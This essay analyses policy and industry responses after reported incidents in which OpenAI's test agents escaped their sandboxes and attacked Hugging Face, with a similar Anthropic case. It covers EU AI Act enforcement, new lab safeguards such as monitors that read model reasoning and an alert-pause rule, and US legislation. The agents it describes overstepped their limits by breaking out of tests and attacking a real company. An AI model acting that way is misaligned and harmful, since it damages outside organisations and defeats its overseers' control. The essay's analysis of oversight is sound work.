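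Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told reporters as she arrived that global competition was so intense that no company seemed to be investing enough time and resources in testing (AFP in CR Hoy, *La IA podría causar “incidentes graves” en uno o dos años*, 2026). The Irish Times also reported her view that hacking incidents and rogue AI undermine trust in the technology.

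Her point about competition is close to what Hassabis has said since 2025. But the incidents happened during tests, so another month of the same cybersecurity exercises would have given the agents more time to find a way out. Extra time would help if companies spent some of it checking the sandbox before putting a model inside, which is roughly what Hassabis's proposal for offline testing would achieve.

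### What followed the incidents

In late July, within days of OpenAI's admission, a Platformer columnist complained in *A big week for AI denialism* that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack on Hugging Face implied. He discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. There have been a fair number of responses since then.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Binding? | Under way before July? | Link to the incidents |
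|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Letter from more than 1,100 AI company employees | No | Possibly | Loose |
| 2 August | EU starts enforcing its rules on AI models | Yes | Yes, scheduled in advance | None |
| By 26 August | OpenAI's training pause and new safeguards | No | Partly | Direct |
| By 1 September | Anthropic's pause and new safeguards | No | Apparently not | Direct |
| September | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Only if it becomes law | Unclear | Loose |
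| By 9 September | First EU requests for information | Companies must answer | Powers planned | Unclear |
| By 14 October | EU requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins | Companies must answer | No | Direct |
| November | Dario Amodei's plan for legislation | No | Partly | Loose |
| 16 November | California's suit against OpenAI | If the court rules against OpenAI | No | Direct |
| 4 December | Report that the EU plans formal investigations | Not yet | No | Direct |

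The first seven predate the summit or were public by the day it was held, so the Dublin remark cannot have caused them. Nothing reported about the other three connects them to the remark.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI's first statements left many people in the industry dissatisfied. Its president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions about the incident at a round table on 23 July, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The company then promised a technical report, but gave no date. On 25 July Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence, ITPro reported. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's announcement "very obviously a PR announcement first and a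 mea culpa second".

In the post accompanying the 26 August technical report, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the latest models it intended to release. It moved staff to security and safety work and had outsiders or its own teams attack its defences to find weaknesses. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while some other research was slowly resuming. OpenAI described the cost and delay as significant but gave no figures.

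It also announced changes to how it trains and tests models:

- Sandboxes are more isolated, and a breach of one service should no longer be enough to reach the internet.
- Automated monitors must read the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in training or evaluation. For its stronger Astra models, the rule covers all other use of tools too.
- Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
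- Training increasingly rewards agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It also teaches them to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them.

The 30-minute rule is probably the most important change for people on call. The most serious alerts now stop a run unless someone finds a reason to continue, whereas in June runs continued by default. The rule's effect depends heavily on which alerts count as most serious, and a message board that looked like a curiosity in May might not have qualified.

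The change in training addresses the persistence that helped cause the incident. In the model Bouke used to compare agent failures, it should raise *g*, the chance that an agent stops safely at each attempt. OpenAI has not yet published evidence of how much the change raises *g* on impossible tasks.

Monitoring is harder to judge. The outside investigators had found AI analysis of the agents' records unreliable, and Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, sees this as a reason to doubt OpenAI's plan. Kahn prefers the access controls and network monitoring that security teams already use against disloyal employees. But recognising that something is wrong and alerting a person, which is all a monitor has to do, is somewhat different from explaining days of complicated activity, as the investigators needed AI to do. OpenAI's retrospective tests suggest its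 monitors can recognise behaviour that OpenAI already knows about and raise an alert.

OpenAI attributes these measures to the attack and, "separately", to the capabilities of Astra, which it was preparing to release. It would presumably have introduced some of them even without the attack.

Critics also asked why OpenAI had limited the outside investigation and why, as Kahn reports, it had failed to preserve about 10% of the agents' activity logs. Peter Wildeford, who had preferred government action to Hassabis's July plan, compared the case to an aircraft maker restricting the inquiry into a crash. Kahn concludes that a regulator should be able to compel labs to hand over evidence, though none of OpenAI's new rules would give outsiders that power.

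### Anthropic and the employees' letter

Anthropic paused its high-risk evaluations and some reinforcement learning, Kahn reported on 1 September. It strengthened its sandboxes and added classifiers, programs that monitor a model in real time and are meant to stop it if it tries to escape a test. It also tightened its requirements for outside evaluators, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing Mythos when one of the most serious incidents occurred.

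Anthropic took these steps voluntarily and could reverse them. It also asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" through which labs could coordinate a slowdown. "Lawful" matters because competition law may prevent rivals from agreeing among themselves to hold back products. A lab that wants its rivals to slow down too therefore has a legal reason, as well as a commercial one, to ask for government help.

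More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had already asked for something similar in an open letter of 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does more and more of the work of building AI. They published the letter a week after OpenAI admitted its role at Hugging Face, but organising that many signatories may well have taken longer, and the letter covers much more than sandbox escapes.

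The letter is useful evidence of opinion inside the industry because its signatories work for the companies that would have to slow down, though it commits nobody to doing so. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later used the letter's language in the title of his own proposal.

### Europe's questions

The European Union had planned its powers before the incidents. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the most capable models, started enforcing the AI Act on 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Virkkunen had said earlier that requests for information would become mandatory that month, as would access to models where necessary, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The same article reports that 40 of the Office's 140 staff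 work on AI safety.

The Commission had sent its first requests by early September. *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026) reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and went to only some developers of the most advanced models because the Commission had already been in close contact with others. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 9 October Virkkunen told the AI Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, that one question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

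Five days before Hassabis spoke, the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had called the Hugging Face incident a warning shot in July.

On the morning of the summit, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the two companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In her Dublin speech, Virkkunen confirmed that the Office had sent requests but did not name the recipients. She also said AI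 "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

Accounts differ on who received questions. Virkkunen told reporters in Dublin that the EU had written to all the major AI companies, while the September reports described a smaller group. The Commission may have widened its inquiry in between, or sent a separate set of questions about the incidents.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, a plan still attributed to unnamed sources as of 6 December. The Commission could open them in December, but the decision might slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission had asked for more detail about the breaches and whether they affected any organisation based in the EU. Its spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information"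 and was assessing the replies.

If the Commission finds a violation, it can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). For a company with an annual turnover of $40 billion, the maximum would be $1.2 billion. That is large enough to matter, though perhaps not to a company that believes it would lose the lead if it delayed by a few months.

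### Does the AI Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The Commission may struggle to use these powers because the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exclusion puts testing outside the Act, and both OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents happened during tests. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that attacks a real company is acting in the real world, but the rule on real-world testing seems to have been written for planned trials, and neither lab planned an attack.

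According to Stanciuc's summary, people familiar with the Commission's thinking gave Bloomberg a different argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The violation would then be the developer's inadequate precautions, and the break-in would be evidence of it.

That argument looks stronger for a model that a company already sells, because the developer has continuing duties to assess and reduce the model's risks. It looks weaker for the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI never meant to release. If the lawyers are right, a developer could face stricter rules for a mild problem in a product than for a serious one in an unreleased model. A formal investigation might at least establish where this gap in the law is, and legislators could close it by changing the law.

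European leaders returned to the benefits and dangers of AI in Dublin on 13 November, according to Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026). Stanciuc reported that they were due to hear from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who warns that AI could escape human control, and from Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral. A plan for large European computing centres was stalling, so the leaders had to consider how to catch up with the American labs as well as how to restrain them.

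### The American response

The federal government initially pushed in the opposite direction. In early September, about a week after OpenAI published its account of the attack, the G20 held a technology meeting in North Carolina. The Trump administration sought support there for "Carolina Principles" that would discourage countries from creating new AI regulators, according to a France 24 report that Kahn cites. Hassabis was among the executives due to take part. His proposed industry-funded standards body would fit such principles better than a new federal regulator would.

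Light regulation in the United States could also make an international agreement harder. Kahn reports that Beijing made substantive talks on AI conditional on Washington showing that American companies face comparable safety, disclosure and auditing requirements. China may have had other reasons for this demand, but the United States could meet it more easily if it had binding rules.

California went further than the federal government by suing OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). The lawsuit is the American response most clearly tied to an incident, and it could force OpenAI to change its practices if California wins.

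The case may also clarify who is responsible when an agent breaks the law. Hutchins pointed out in July that hacking offences usually require someone to break in *knowingly*, and OpenAI may not have meant to attack Hugging Face. An allegation of inadequate safeguards partly avoids this problem, because it concerns what the company failed to do. However, a judgment could take years, and OpenAI will probably have replaced the models and test systems involved by then.

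Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. Casar has since made a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress.

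The incidents probably helped the bill's supporters, but the bill targets much more powerful AI than the agents that attacked Hugging Face. In early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and was still asking for a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (December 2026).

Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he outlined a law that falls between a ban and voluntary standards. It would require frontier labs to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators working inside the company. The government could block risky training, and a lab would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

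This plan would cover more of what went wrong in July than Hassabis's proposal would, because evaluators inside OpenAI could have seen the unreleased research model and the warnings from May and June. It follows Amodei's September call for a slowdown, but it is not binding unless Congress adopts it.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The objection has some force, as it did against the lab leaders' earlier plans. But the waiting period would first restrict the labs with the strongest models, including Anthropic. A company that wanted only to burden its rivals would be unlikely to ask for government power to stop its own training.

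### Attacks by people using AI

Official warnings about AI and hacking increased in the autumn, but most concerned human attackers. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, November 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The agency said the attacks were faster and cheaper than before but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, December 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...*).

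These attacks are closer to the AI-driven cyber risks that Hassabis described in July, and they should not count as the larger incidents he forecast in Dublin, where he was discussing agents that act without a human attacker's instructions. The remedies also differ. A better sandbox keeps a lab's own agents from escaping, but it doesn't stop a criminal who has downloaded an open model.

### Did development slow down?

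OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some work, but there is little sign that frontier AI development slowed overall. OpenAI still described Astra as "upcoming" on 26 August. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon was out by 13 October. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was available for comparison about a week later.

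The new models were also substantially better. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* that Fable 5.2 scored 174 on an index that combines many benchmarks, five points above GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point gain would normally take a little over four months, but this one took about two.

A pause in training can take months to affect releases, however. Labs had probably done much of the training for the autumn's models before the incidents became public, and a run that OpenAI postponed in August might have produced a model for 2027. Nobody outside OpenAI knows when it originally planned to release Astra, so the pause may have delayed the release by weeks without these dates showing it.

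In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Five days later, Anthropic said it had reached the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy, a judgment based mainly on what it expected from future models.

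Progress might have been even faster without the summer pause, so METR's estimate does not show that the pause had no effect. But the pause was evidently too short or too narrow to outweigh the help Anthropic's researchers were getting from AI. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers, so outsiders cannot work out how long the pause delayed progress.
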